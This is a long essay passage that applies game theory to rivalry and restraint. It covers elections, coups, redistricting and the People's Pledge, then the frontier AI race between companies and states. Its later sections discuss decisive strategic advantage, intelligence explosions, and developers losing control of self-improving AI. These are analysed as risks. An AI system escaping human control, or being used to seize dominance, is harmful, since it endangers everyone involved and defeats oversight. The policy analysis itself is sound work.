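Hiding the arsenals reduced strikes to 10 per cent of pairs. Players who were ahead did not know it, and attacking a stronger opponent would have disabled only the attacker. This secrecy is consistent with Schelling's advice to reassure an enemy by letting it see that no attack is coming, because it concealed the players' strength, whereas Schelling wanted governments to reveal their intentions. A government can similarly announce that it has a submarine fleet without revealing where the submarines are.

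Peace also lasted longer when it was worth more. The researchers took the version in which one player started ahead and let each pair bargain over seven dollars in every round. Without a deal, each player received the usual earnings of 1.70 to 3.40 dollars. Players who agreed on a split received their shares instead, so a deal could leave both better off. A strike ended the bargaining for good. The share of pairs in which somebody struck fell from 70 to 27 per cent, although players spent about as much on rockets as before.

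## Election campaigns, where one side wins on a known date and another election follows

An election campaign ends on a known date and only one candidate wins the office, so each election has a last round and a prize that ends that contest. But unlike a player who has been disarmed, the losing party normally keeps most of its supporters and can compete again a few years later.

The threat of retaliation affects candidates and their parties differently. A candidate who plans to retire has no later election in which opponents could retaliate. A party that expects to compete for decades has many, but it has to act through candidates and leaders whose careers are much shorter.

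### What retaliation can cost a party

Suppose two parties are level in the race for an office worth 100 to each. If both avoid personal attacks, each has an even chance and expects 50. If only one attacks, its chance rises to 60 per cent. If both attack, the effects cancel out and each again has an even chance.

Unless a fight harms both sides, for example by using up money or damaging both reputations, mutual attacks are no worse for either party than mutual restraint, and the threat of retaliation deters nobody. If that harm lowers each side's payoff by 5, the payoffs are 50 for mutual restraint (R), 60 for attacking a restrained opponent (T) and 45 for mutual attacks (P). Restraint then requires a discount factor of at least 10/15, or about 0.67.

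Elections are years apart, so the next one may not carry enough weight to justify restraint. A party that discounts the future by 5 per cent a year gives an election four years away a weight of about 0.81, which is enough. At 10 per cent, the weight is 0.66, which is slightly too low. A leader who discounts by 5 per cent but has only an even chance of still being in charge gives the next election a weight of about 0.41. A party may therefore have good reason to hold back even when the person running its campaign does not.

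A candidate can also answer an attack with another in the same campaign. This threat weakens as polling day approaches, because a reply takes time to prepare and broadcast. Nobody can answer an attack made on the last evening, and candidates who expect one then may have less reason to hold back earlier, by backward induction.

### When candidates attack

Skaperdas and Grofman (1995), in *Modeling Negative Campaigning*, studied how candidates for a single office divide their resources between promoting themselves and attacking an opponent. With two candidates, the front-runner campaigns more positively and less negatively than the challenger. One possible reason is that the front-runner has more supporters to lose. For example, if the front-runner has 45 per cent of voters and the challenger 30, an attack that drives away a tenth of the target's supporters takes 4.5 percentage points from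 the front-runner but only 3 from the challenger.

Audrey Haynes and Staci Rhine in 1998, and Richard Lau and Gerald Pomper in 2002, found that trailing candidates attack more often than front-runners. David Damore found in 2002 that attacks are more common in close races and near the end of a campaign. The pattern varies between countries. *Going Negative in Comparative Perspective*, which uses advertisements from Brazil, Colombia and Mexico, argues that campaign strategy also depends on the electoral system and on how established the political system is.

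A fading threat of retaliation could explain the late attacks, but there are other explanations. Ganesh Sitaraman (2014) notes in *Contracting Around Citizens United* that candidates spend the early weeks introducing themselves and save scarce money for the end. Attacking also tends to lower voters' opinion of the attacker, which is a reason to hold back even if the opponent never replies. So the timing alone doesn't show that fear of retaliation kept candidates polite earlier.

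### Why losers accept defeat

The most serious breach in an election is to reject the result, or to win and never hold another election. Since the Second World War, power has changed hands through 555 elections and 320 coups, according to Adam Przeworski (2024) in *Democracy*. His 1999 essay *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* explains why losers often comply even if they feel no duty to.

In the essay's model, a coin toss, not necessarily a fair one, decides who governs. The winner takes the larger share of what there is to divide, and the loser gets the rest until the next toss. The loser might gain in the short run by rebelling, and the winner by cancelling the next toss. Peace lasts if each side expects more from continuing to take part than from violent conflict. For the loser, the share it gets in opposition plus its chances of winning later must be worth more than a fight.

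Suppose the winner takes 70 per cent in each term, the loser takes 30, and both sides discount each later term by a factor of 0.8. If one term's total is worth 1, taking everything from the current term onwards is worth 5. Rebelling gives the loser an even chance of taking everything, but fighting reduces the expected payoff by 0.5, so rebellion is worth 2.0. If a fair coin decides each later election, accepting defeat is worth 2.3, and the loser complies. If the coin favours the incumbent nine times out of ten, accepting defeat is worth only 1.94, and the loser rebels.

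In this example the loser needs at least a 12.5 per cent chance of winning each toss. If the winner took 90 per cent instead of 70, the loser would need a 37.5 per cent chance. Limits on what a government can do to its opponents therefore make an uneven contest easier to accept.

Przeworski argues that a vote, unlike a coin toss, shows both sides roughly how many people would resist if either broke the rules, although it is a poorer guide to who would win a fight where a small professional army could defeat a large crowd. The loser's remaining strength also deters the winner from cancelling the next election.

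Przeworski then lets the winner change the rules, including its own chance of re-election and its share of the benefits. Incumbents still hold back if a rebellion would do enough damage to both sides, because they would rather take less than provoke one. But a ruler with permanent control over everything the constitution leaves open could use it to weaken opponents until they could no longer rebel. The commitment problem returns because the ruler cannot credibly promise not to do this. Przeworski thinks rivals take turns holding this control because no contract could cover every use of it.

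Defeat is also harder to accept if it may be permanent. In LSE's *Peaceful transitions of power have been rare in modern states* (2014), Przeworski recalls telling a Polish communist reformer that the regime would lose a competitive election. The reformer replied that the important question was "what we would lose". A ruling party that expects to return to office can tolerate a defeat, but if its leaders expect prison or exile, defeat is closer to a decisive loss.

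The historical record available to Przeworski in the 1990s fits this account. Democracies were more likely to fall when one party held over two-thirds of legislative seats. Parliamentary democracies had an expected life of 72 years, compared with 21 for presidential ones. Przeworski suspects this is because sitting presidents rarely lose. They won about two-thirds of the elections they contested, and most left office only because of term limits.

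But these are correlations, and income predicted survival much better than any of them. Democracies with an income per person below $1,000 had an expected life of about eight years. No democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1976. One possible reason is that people in rich countries have more to lose from fighting.

### When power makes it easier to keep power

In *Cooperation under the Shadow of Political Inequality*, Rosokha, Lyu and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when past winners have an advantage in the next contest. They recruited 288 people at Purdue University to play in groups of three, and each round had a seven-in-eight chance of being followed by another. Each player was one person in half the sessions and a pair of people deciding together in the other half.

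Each round had two stages. In the first, each player chose between a safe payoff of 60 and a joint project, whose participants divided its benefits according to their power. If all three players joined with equal power, each earned 110, but a player who joined alone earned 40 and one who joined with a single partner earned 50. In the second stage, players could spend their earnings to gain power for the next round.

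In half the sessions, only current spending determined future power. If two players with 60 and 40 per cent of the power spent equally, they started the next round with equal power. In the other half, existing power multiplied the effect of spending, so the same two players would stay at 60 and 40 if they spent equally. The stronger player could then use a small lead to build a larger one. With these payoffs, a player with less than about 10 per cent of the power does better by leaving the project, even if both others stay in.

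The table gives the percentage of choices to cooperate.

| Players | Games | No incumbency advantage | Incumbency advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 1–5 | 57.8 | 43.1 |
| Individuals | 6–10 | 48.4 | 24.2 |
| Pairs | 1–5 | 49.5 | 36.7 |
| Pairs | 6–10 | 37.1 | 31.4 |

Across all 20 of their games, individuals cooperated 50.8 per cent of the time without the advantage and 33.0 per cent with it. Allowing for players' characteristics and past experience, Rosokha and colleagues estimate that the advantage lowered cooperation among individuals by about 22 percentage points in the first ten games. For pairs, the estimate is about 9 points, though the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant.

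Rosokha and colleagues describe the result as a rapid breakdown of cooperation. But cooperation also declined within games that had no incumbency advantage. In games 6 to 10 without the advantage, 86.7 per cent of individuals cooperated in the first round, but the average over all rounds was 48.4 per cent. The advantage made this decline worse, even without eliminating the players who fell behind.

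### A penalty that arrives before polling day

In the 2012 race for a US Senate seat in Massachusetts, Scott Brown, the Republican incumbent, and Elizabeth Warren, his Democratic challenger, found a way to punish a breach of their agreement without waiting for another election. Outside groups had already spent millions of dollars on advertisements about the two candidates. In January they signed the "People's Pledge", whose text appears in Blue Mass Group's *Warren and Brown sign agreement to fend off third party advertising* (2012).

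If an outside group advertised in support of one candidate or against the other, the candidate who benefited had to give half the cost to a charity of the opponent's choice. The candidate had to pay within three days of learning the cost, length and source of the advertisements. The pledge covered television, radio and the internet, and counted the national and state parties as outside groups. In a joint letter, the candidates warned such groups that "your spending will damage the candidate you intend to help".

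Brown's campaign paid twice, both times for advertisements in March. It first paid $327 for a small group's online advertisements, then $35,545 for an oil industry group's radio advertisements, according to ABC News' *Scott Brown Donates $35K to Autism Charity to Satisfy Anti-Super PAC Pledge* (2012). The campaign argued that the pledge did not cover the radio advertisements because they were about an issue rather than the election, but paid anyway.

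Common Cause's *A Plea for A Pledge* (2013) compared the Massachusetts race with competitive Senate races in Virginia, Wisconsin and Ohio. Outside groups accounted for 9 per cent of spending in Massachusetts and an average of 57 per cent in the other three. In Massachusetts, 36 per cent of television advertisements were negative, compared with 84 per cent elsewhere. Common Cause campaigns for such pledges, and four states are too few to separate the pledge's effect from other differences between the states. Even with the pledge, the race cost $77 million, making it the most expensive Senate race up to that time.

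The fine alone may not explain the low outside spending. A group that spent $100,000 would cost its candidate $50,000, so it could still help if its advertising was more than half as effective per dollar as the candidate's own. Sitaraman, who worked for Warren's campaign while it was drafting the pledge, thinks the main deterrent to breaking the pledge was bad publicity. A court could not have enforced the pledge before the election, but reporters could quickly find out who had bought advertising and whether a candidate had paid the fine.

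An earlier Massachusetts agreement had no such penalty. In 1996 the Senate candidates John Kerry and William Weld each agreed to spend no more than $6.9 million. Weeks before the election, each accused the other of breaking the limit, and the agreement collapsed. The People's Pledge lasted until election day, although a group linked to the Republican strategist Karl Rove paid for recorded phone calls against Warren that autumn. The pledge did not cover phone calls, and Warren's campaign did not ask Brown to pay the penalty.

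Another weakness is that a group can pretend to support a candidate to trigger the fine. Wachob (2015), in *The People's Pledge Gimmick*, raises this objection and argues that the pledge deprives voters of independent views. Wachob also found that no other pair of opposing congressional candidates had signed one for a general election, despite dozens of proposals. Such a pledge seldom affects both sides equally, but Brown and Warren may have agreed because each expected the other to receive more outside money. When Brown ran for the Senate in New Hampshire two years later, he refused to sign one, according to Public Citizen's *Secret, Outside Money Will Dominate NH Senate Contest* (2014).

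### Retaliating with maps

American states normally redraw their congressional districts once a decade, after the census. In many states the governing party draws the map, and both parties have used this power to help their own candidates, a practice called gerrymandering. States less often redraw their maps mid-decade without a court order, though Texas did so in 2003.

In 2025 President Trump asked Texas Republicans to redraw the state's congressional map again. Democratic legislators left the state to block a vote, but Texas adopted a new map that August. California's Democratic legislature proposed a map favouring Democrats, and voters approved it in November. Cameron (2026), in *Why Republican redistricting flopped*, describes California's map as a direct response to Texas.

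Alabama, Florida, Louisiana, North Carolina, Ohio, Tennessee and Utah also changed their maps before the 2026 midterms. Most of the changes nationally were Republican efforts to gain seats, but Ohio's constitution required a new map, and Utah's followed a court ruling that led to a Democratic-leaning district in Salt Lake City. In June 2026, the Associated Press judged that Republicans had won the contest over maps (*Republicans won the redistricting battle*, ABC News, 2026).

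Democrats nevertheless won the House in November, flipping more than 40 seats according to CBS News' *Democrats have now flipped over 40 House seats* (2026). Nine of the districts that Republicans had redrawn in their own favour were rated toss-up, lean Democratic or likely Democratic, and Cameron reports that Republicans lost all nine.

Rakich (2026), in *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?*, found that Republicans won more seats with the redrawn maps than they otherwise would have. Early reports had concluded that the Republican plan failed, but a party can lose many of its redrawn seats and still do better than under the old maps. The new maps helped Republicans in Texas and Florida. North Carolina's may have been a "dummymander", a map that backfires, typically because the party has spread its voters too thinly.

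A new map is public, so California could see the breach at once and answer it before the next election. That possibility did not deter Texas. One reason may be that the two parties could not retaliate equally, since each can redraw maps only in states it controls, and some states restrict how a party can do so. California's Democrats, for example, had to win a statewide vote first. The retaliation also threatened the seats of California's Republican representatives, who had no vote on the Texas map, rather than those of the people who had committed the breach.

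## How far frontier AI development resembles each contest

Frontier AI development is the effort to build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. A few American companies lead, and Chinese companies follow closely. Politicians in Washington describe it as a race between the two countries. Unlike an election, it has no set date for deciding a winner, and nobody knows whether it will ever have a final winner.

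The table compares frontier AI development with the contests described so far. Companies and states have separate rows because they compete for different things and can respond to defeat differently.

| Contest | Can the loser respond? | Can rivals divide the prize? | Can rivals see each other's progress? | Does the end have a date? | Do the same players return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated contracts | Yes, in the next round | Yes | Yes, after each round | No | Yes |
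| Patent race | Only until someone finishes | Partly, through licences and substitutes | Often not | No | Usually |
| First strike | Only if its weapons survive | They can share peace, but not victory | Weapons partly, intentions hardly | No | Only if both survive |
| Election | Yes, at the next election | Not the office itself | Mostly | Yes | Parties do, candidates often don't |
| AI companies | Yes, so far | Yes, they share the market | Released models only | No | Yes, so far |
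| States competing over AI | Yes, unless one gains lasting dominance | Wealth, but not dominance | Poorly | No | Yes, unless one gains lasting dominance |

AI companies currently most resemble firms that bid for one contract after another. A company that falls behind can release a better model a few months later and win customers back. Secrecy makes the contest somewhat like a patent race, since a rival may have an unreleased model well ahead of anything it sells. But nobody awards the first company an exclusive right to build a capable model, so the others keep building their own.

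The comparison with a first strike applies mainly to states. If a rival's lead in AI could take away a government's ability to retaliate, for instance by revealing where its missile submarines are, the government would have reason to fear that lead as it fears a surprise attack.

Frontier AI development resembles elections least. It has no known last round, so restraint cannot break down because players reason backwards from a deadline. But if the AI contest ends, it will probably be because somebody wins, and a player can bring that ending closer by abandoning restraint.

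### How quickly the lead changes hands

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, led an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many ability tests for about a year. The next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed hands 17 times after GPT-4 lost it in February 2024, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. These figures are for individual models, so some changes may have been between models from the same company.

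Companies also release models often enough to respond to each other quickly. Epoch AI lists six successive versions of GPT-5 between August 2025 and April 2026. One came out on 5 February 2026, the same day as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026) describes how OpenAI looked unstoppable until the autumn of 2025, when Google became the front-runner, and how Anthropic had replaced Google by spring.

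If each seven-week stay at the top counts as a round, a company that discounts the future by 10 per cent a year gives the next round a weight of about 0.99, compared with the 0.66 that a political party with the same discount rate gives the next election. A weight of 0.99 is more than enough for the threat of retaliation to sustain restraint in an ordinary repeated game, but it may not be enough in a game that one player can win outright.

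A company can lose the lead without losing its income. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026, with about $21 billion from OpenAI and $9 billion from Anthropic. By 31 October, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI with a run rate of about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI still more than doubled its run rate, to about $50 billion.

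Even that gap comes partly from different accounting methods, as Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. When a customer pays $100 for AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. OpenAI's figure would be about $70 billion under Anthropic's method, so the company in second place earned nearly as much as the one in first, whereas it would have earned nothing in the standard patent race.

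The followers earn much less from AI than the leaders. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 per cent as much from it as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

Falling behind could become more dangerous as companies take on larger bills. Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, which is about eleven times its yearly run rate. It expects about half to fall due by the end of 2030. Such a company might not survive a long spell in third place, and the contest would then look more like Wiseman's price wars. But bankruptcy might not remove the competitor, since a data centre, like a railroad, can keep operating after its owner goes bankrupt.

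### How far behind the followers are

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and run the models. These open-weight models give a rough measure of how fast others can catch up. For each one, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as well on a general index.

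On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind the frontier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. A model's lag grows until its successor is released, and Kimi had been only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights a month earlier. Using a different index, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in early 2026.

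The lag is longer for the skills needed to break into computer systems. In October 2026 Epoch AI put it at six to seven months. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. AISI describes the gap as time to prepare, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before anyone can download the same abilities.

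Estimates of China's position go out of date quickly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Moonshot released a model that rivalled the leading American models on important benchmarks. General benchmarks measure something different from cyber skills, so the release doesn't refute Amodei's estimate.

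In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned in November that the gap could widen to as much as nine months. Ahmed cites American controls on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). However, Fortune (2026) reports that Meituan, a Chinese company best known for food delivery, said it had trained a 1.6-trillion-parameter model entirely on Chinese-made processors.

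All these comparisons may understate the lead. They cover only released models, and Raschka notes that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Followers can also tune their models to well-known tests. The lag between laboratories may therefore be longer than the three months between their products, and this private lead matters more when judging whether a rival could win outright.

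### The case for a decisive endpoint

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the idea of a decisive strategic advantage in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The term means a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination", according to the definition quoted in *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025). Nobody could retaliate against a state with such a lead, so a breach that secured it would be a decisive win.

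A lead of a few months seems far too small to be decisive. Those who think it could be enough usually expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI becomes good enough at AI research to build a better AI, which does the research faster still. Bostrom compares the leader's head start with the length of this takeoff. If AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a few days, a project one month ahead could finish before its nearest rival began. If the same rise took decades, several rivals would go through it at roughly the same time.

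A less dramatic acceleration could also enlarge a lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if developers keep scaling AI up without agreeing to slow down. If AI itself improved at ten times its present pace, a 93-day lead would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace. The follower would speed up too, 93 days later, and would catch up if progress then levelled off, so the leader might have only a short time to use its advantage.

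AI already does much of the work at AI companies. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, was doubling roughly every month when valued at the prices customers pay. That rate cannot last long, since a year of it would multiply usage by about 4,000. The estimate measures how much the researchers use AI, not how much faster they make discoveries. Rendall and colleagues think the importance of coding agents to AI engineering is arguably an early stage of an intelligence explosion.

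The possibility became a public issue in September 2026, when the heads of several rival companies called for slower development. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin attributes the alarm partly to the prospect of models building their successors without human help. Martin thinks people would lose control of models whose abilities they could no longer match.

Others doubt the feedback would be so strong. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that improvements become harder to find as the easy ones run out, and that research can go only as fast as its slowest part. If the difficulty of each new advance grows faster than AI's research ability, progress slows instead of exploding. Rendall and colleagues count Thorstad's paper among the best arguments against an explosion, although they take the danger seriously.

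### From a lead to dominance

A leading developer would have to get through several steps before its lead became permanent, and each could fail.

1. **It is still ahead when the acceleration begins.** With a median stay at the top of seven weeks, today's leader may not be the one that benefits. A private lead could last longer than the public one.

2. **The acceleration widens the gap.** Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Miles Brundage and Grace Werner, who point out that adding more computing power and data brings diminishing returns. Pushing the frontier forward is then harder than catching up with it. But future AI might find more efficient ways to train models, and those gains need not shrink in the same way.

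3. **Rivals cannot copy the result.** They can distil a model if they have access to its answers, or steal its weights. On a scale of security from 1 to 5, where 5 means a company could keep out the best-resourced states, experts generally place AI companies at 2 or 3. A thief would still need the skill and computing power to run the model and improve it.

4. **Better AI turns into power over others.** Factories have to make weapons, and armies have to learn to use them. An AI that could find every submarine or build a leak-proof missile defence might remove a rival's nuclear deterrent, but James Fearon, who devised the earlier model of rising and declining states, argues that countermeasures could defeat such attempts even by a superintelligence.

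5. **Rivals do not stop it in time.** A state that expected a rival to dominate it could sabotage data centres or bomb them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think either would halt the work at a given site almost at once, and that no company can currently prevent a determined attack.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add the more general objection that power may depend on the size of the gap between rivals. People who imagine a race to a finishing line tend to assume instead that some level of AI gives control over everyone at the level below. If the gap is what matters, AI at level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15 but have little hold over rivals at level 29, so reaching level 30 first would not decide the contest.

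If each of the five steps has a 70 per cent chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have, the chance of getting through all five is about 17 per cent. Nobody knows the real figures, and an AI able to take the second step might make the later ones much easier. The example shows only that someone can find every step plausible and still think the outcome unlikely.

### Why the spread of a technology may matter more than inventing it

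The political scientist Jeffrey Ding disputes the idea that being first with a technology decides which country becomes strongest. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that general-purpose technologies, which many industries can use, such as electricity and computing, raise a country's power by spreading through its whole economy. This process, called diffusion, takes decades. A country gains most by training large numbers of ordinary engineers to apply the technology, even if another country invented it. In Ding's account, the United States rose ahead of its rivals before the First World War by spreading new manufacturing methods widely, although Germany led in the chemical industry.

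Ding and Allan Dafoe applied similar reasoning to armies in 2023. From the history of earlier general-purpose technologies, they thought it rather unlikely that a state could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain that, on this view, military strength depends mainly on having many of the most important weapons, such as drones. Slow progress in robotics would limit how fast even a very capable AI could help make them.

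The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish inventing new AI methods from building useful products, and both from the much slower changes in how people and organisations work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to meet similar limits, especially where mistakes are dangerous and organisations have to test each use before relying on it. They also distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings, and think people can control how much power AI systems get. A laboratory with a sudden breakthrough would still have to wait for the rest of the world to adopt it.

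China may be well placed for a contest of this kind. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that cheap open models help Chinese companies put AI into factories, logistics networks and robots, which then generate data from real use. American companies cannot easily reproduce this advantage, even if they stay ahead on benchmarks. Fortune reported that in mid-July 2026 the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace of AI models for developers, were all Chinese.

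The historical argument has two weaknesses. First, unlike electric motors, AI may be able to do some of the engineering and training that made earlier technologies slow to spread. Second, adoption is already quick by some measures. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026, and You and Bye say that the two are growing at least about as fast as any company of their size ever has. But buying AI services is much easier than reorganising a business around them, so revenue alone does not prove Narayanan and Kapoor wrong.

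The other weakness is that a state might not need its whole economy to adopt AI to disable an enemy, since it can deploy software abroad without building new factories. In April 2026, two closed models showed some of the largest jumps in cyber skills that AISI had seen since it began testing. A six-month lead might therefore be much more useful for attacking computer networks than for producing drones. Even so, a cyberattack could remove a nuclear power's ability to retaliate only by disabling its missiles and submarines.

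### What a company could win and what a state could win

A company's decisive win would most likely be commercial. It might build a model so much better or cheaper that its competitors could no longer pay for the next round of research. A larger win would bring it into conflict with governments, which can regulate a company, break it up or take it over. Its defeated competitors could also ask courts and regulators for help. A company could dominate the world only if its own government failed to notice in time, or chose to support it.

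States have no such authority above them, so decisive strategic advantage matters most in their contest. They also have options that companies lack, including espionage, sabotage and war. Like a second-strike capability, these make it harder for any state to win outright. But submarines that can retaliate after an attack give their owner a reason to wait, whereas sabotage is useful only before the rival has won, so a state that fears losing has a reason to act early. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that this could lead to preventive war, particularly if the leading state cannot credibly promise not to dominate the others.

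Ruining a company is also different from defeating its country. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts three American companies at the frontier and a changing group of dozens in China. If one of the Chinese companies failed, the others could continue its work.

States have a harder time judging each other's progress than companies that sell to the same customers do. Governments can count planes and missiles, but Rendall and colleagues point out that AI capabilities can't easily be counted and that tests of them are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it was ahead. That increases the danger of war, because both might expect to win.

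### Racing for a prize that may not exist

A rival decides whether to hold back using its own estimate of q, whatever the true value is. Suppose a government accepts the estimate that a leading developer has a 17 per cent chance of turning its lead into dominance, and gives itself an even chance of being that leader. It then puts q at about 8 per cent. With the construction firms' payoffs and a prize of 100 per period, no amount of concern for the future can sustain restraint once q is above about 2 per cent. So this government races, even though it thinks a decisive win is probably impossible.

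If it is right about that, it gains briefly from breaching first and then earns 1 per period instead of the 3 it would have earned through restraint, and its rival does no better. If both imagined a prize of 20 per period instead of 100, they could still deter each other with a discount factor of at least 0.83.

Experience does little to correct a mistaken belief of this kind. Companies have released dozens of leading models and none has settled the contest, but someone who expects an intelligence explosion can reply that the decisive model is still to come. In a patent race, by contrast, everyone finds out when the patent has been granted.

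A government that doubts AI could bring a decisive win may still have to respond to one that believes it, because the believer might steal, sabotage or attack to avoid losing. Similarly, Rendall and colleagues argue that fear of an AI-enabled disarming strike could make states quick to fire nuclear weapons in a crisis, even if AI could never make such a strike possible. The sceptical government may also speed up its own AI work as a precaution, which its rival could take as evidence that a decisive win is possible.

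Beliefs about the rival may also be mistaken. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think in 2025 that a race to human-level AI had begun. Yet in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire human-level general AI, and President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes the opponent more likely to race too.

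Restraint among companies can break down even if none of them expects the winner to dominate the world. Martin describes a widespread, fatalistic assumption in the industry that if somebody can invent self-improving AI, somebody eventually will. A company that thinks this way expects its own restraint to change only who gets there first. Martin says the leading companies see themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which none will slow down without some assurance that the others won't take advantage. Investors add to the pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares at valuations of more than a trillion dollars when their leaders called for a slowdown, and AI stocks fell that week.

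## Whether a disaster that would hit everyone restores restraint

A company or country that wins outright no longer has to fear its rival, but the race may still endanger it. Developers in a hurry might, for example, lose control of an AI system more capable than they are, with results as bad for the winner as for the loser. Such a disaster would wipe out the prize, so the prospect of it might deter a breach of restraint that the threat of retaliation cannot.

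The earlier condition for restraint can include this danger. Patient players, as before, value an evenly matched race at half the prize, v/2. Now let c be the chance that the race ends in a disaster that leaves both sides with nothing. If a breach wins outright with chance q and otherwise starts an even race, patient players hold back when

(1 − c)[qv + (1 − q)v/2] ≤ R.

With a prize of 10 and a reward for restraint of 3, c must be at least 40 per cent if a breach cannot win outright, and at least 52 per cent if it has a one-in-four chance of winning outright. With a prize of 100, c must be at least 94 per cent even if a breach cannot win outright.

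Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe from racing to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly every economically important task. They base the figure on surveys of AI researchers. If c is 15 per cent, racing for a prize of 10 is still worth 4.25, so patient players would race.

However, a disaster could be much worse than ending up with nothing, so its severity can matter as much as its likelihood. If each side counts it as a loss of 8.4 per period rather than a payoff of zero, a 15 per cent chance is enough to make holding back the better choice.

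These figures all compare a race with a peace in which both sides hold back and nobody is in danger. A player who expects the rival to race anyway is instead choosing between racing too and holding back alone.

### When the danger comes from either side

The table shows one side's payoffs in the earlier construction firms example if a breach by either side, or by both, also brings an expected loss of 3 to everyone.

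| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 − 3 = −3 |
| Race | 5 − 3 = 2 | 1 − 3 = −2 |

Holding back is now better if the rival holds back, by 3 to 2, but racing is still better if the rival races, because the loss of 3 comes either way. The prisoner's dilemma has become a game like the one between the homeowner and the burglar, with one equilibrium in which both hold back and another in which both race.

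In this game, holding back is the better choice if the chance that the rival will race is no more than 50 per cent. If the shared loss were 11 instead of 3, the limit would be 90 per cent. A larger disaster therefore makes restraint worthwhile even for a player who thinks the rival will probably race, but no disaster is large enough if the rival is certain to race.

Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of the RAND Corporation reached a similar result in a 2025 model of the race to human-level general AI. According to Tan, they found that the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma once the danger outweighs the advantage of moving first. Mutual restraint then becomes stable, although each side still needs some confidence in the other.

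Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman go further in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). As Roussel and colleagues summarise it, they argue that a race to superintelligence makes both loss of control and war between great powers more likely, so mutual restraint is the only sound strategy for a rational state. On this view, neither side would gain by racing against a rival that had stopped, so the obstacle to restraint is a lack of trust.

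### Why a larger disaster may not deter anyone

Tan disagrees that a sufficiently terrible danger would stop the race. In Tan's model, two players can each deploy a powerful AI system at a cost of I. With probability π the system is safe, and the first to deploy it gains V while the other gets nothing. Otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each of them D. The expected payoffs are

deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

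letting the rival deploy: −(1 − π)D.

The expected loss from a disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both payoffs, so it cancels when a player compares them. Suppose the system is worth 25 if it is safe and costs 10 to deploy, the chance that it is safe is 80 per cent, and each player would lose 100 in a disaster. Deploying first is worth −10, and letting the rival deploy first is worth −20. If each player would lose 1,000 instead, the payoffs are −190 and −200, so deploying first is still better by 10.

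With these numbers, a player deploys as soon as the system is worth more than 12.5. A player with no rival would wait until it was worth 37.5 if D were 100, and 262.5 if D were 1,000. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", because players in it deploy even though they expect to lose by it. If D were 100, an overseer who counted both players' losses would wait until the system was worth 62.5.

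The suicide region grows with D because more of the deployments that would have happened anyway become bad bets. A greater danger does not lead to more deployments, since the lower threshold stays at 12.5.

Tan does describe one case in which a greater danger speeds up the race. Suppose a player thinks its own system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and the rival's only 70. When D is 100, the player's expected loss from a disaster is 20 if it deploys first and 30 if the rival does. That difference raises the advantage of deploying first from 10 to 20, and with D at 1,000 the advantage rises to 110. Tan sees this reasoning in statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who have each presented their own work as a safeguard against less careful or less democratic developers. By the same arithmetic, a player who thought the rival more careful would have a reason to let it go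 first.

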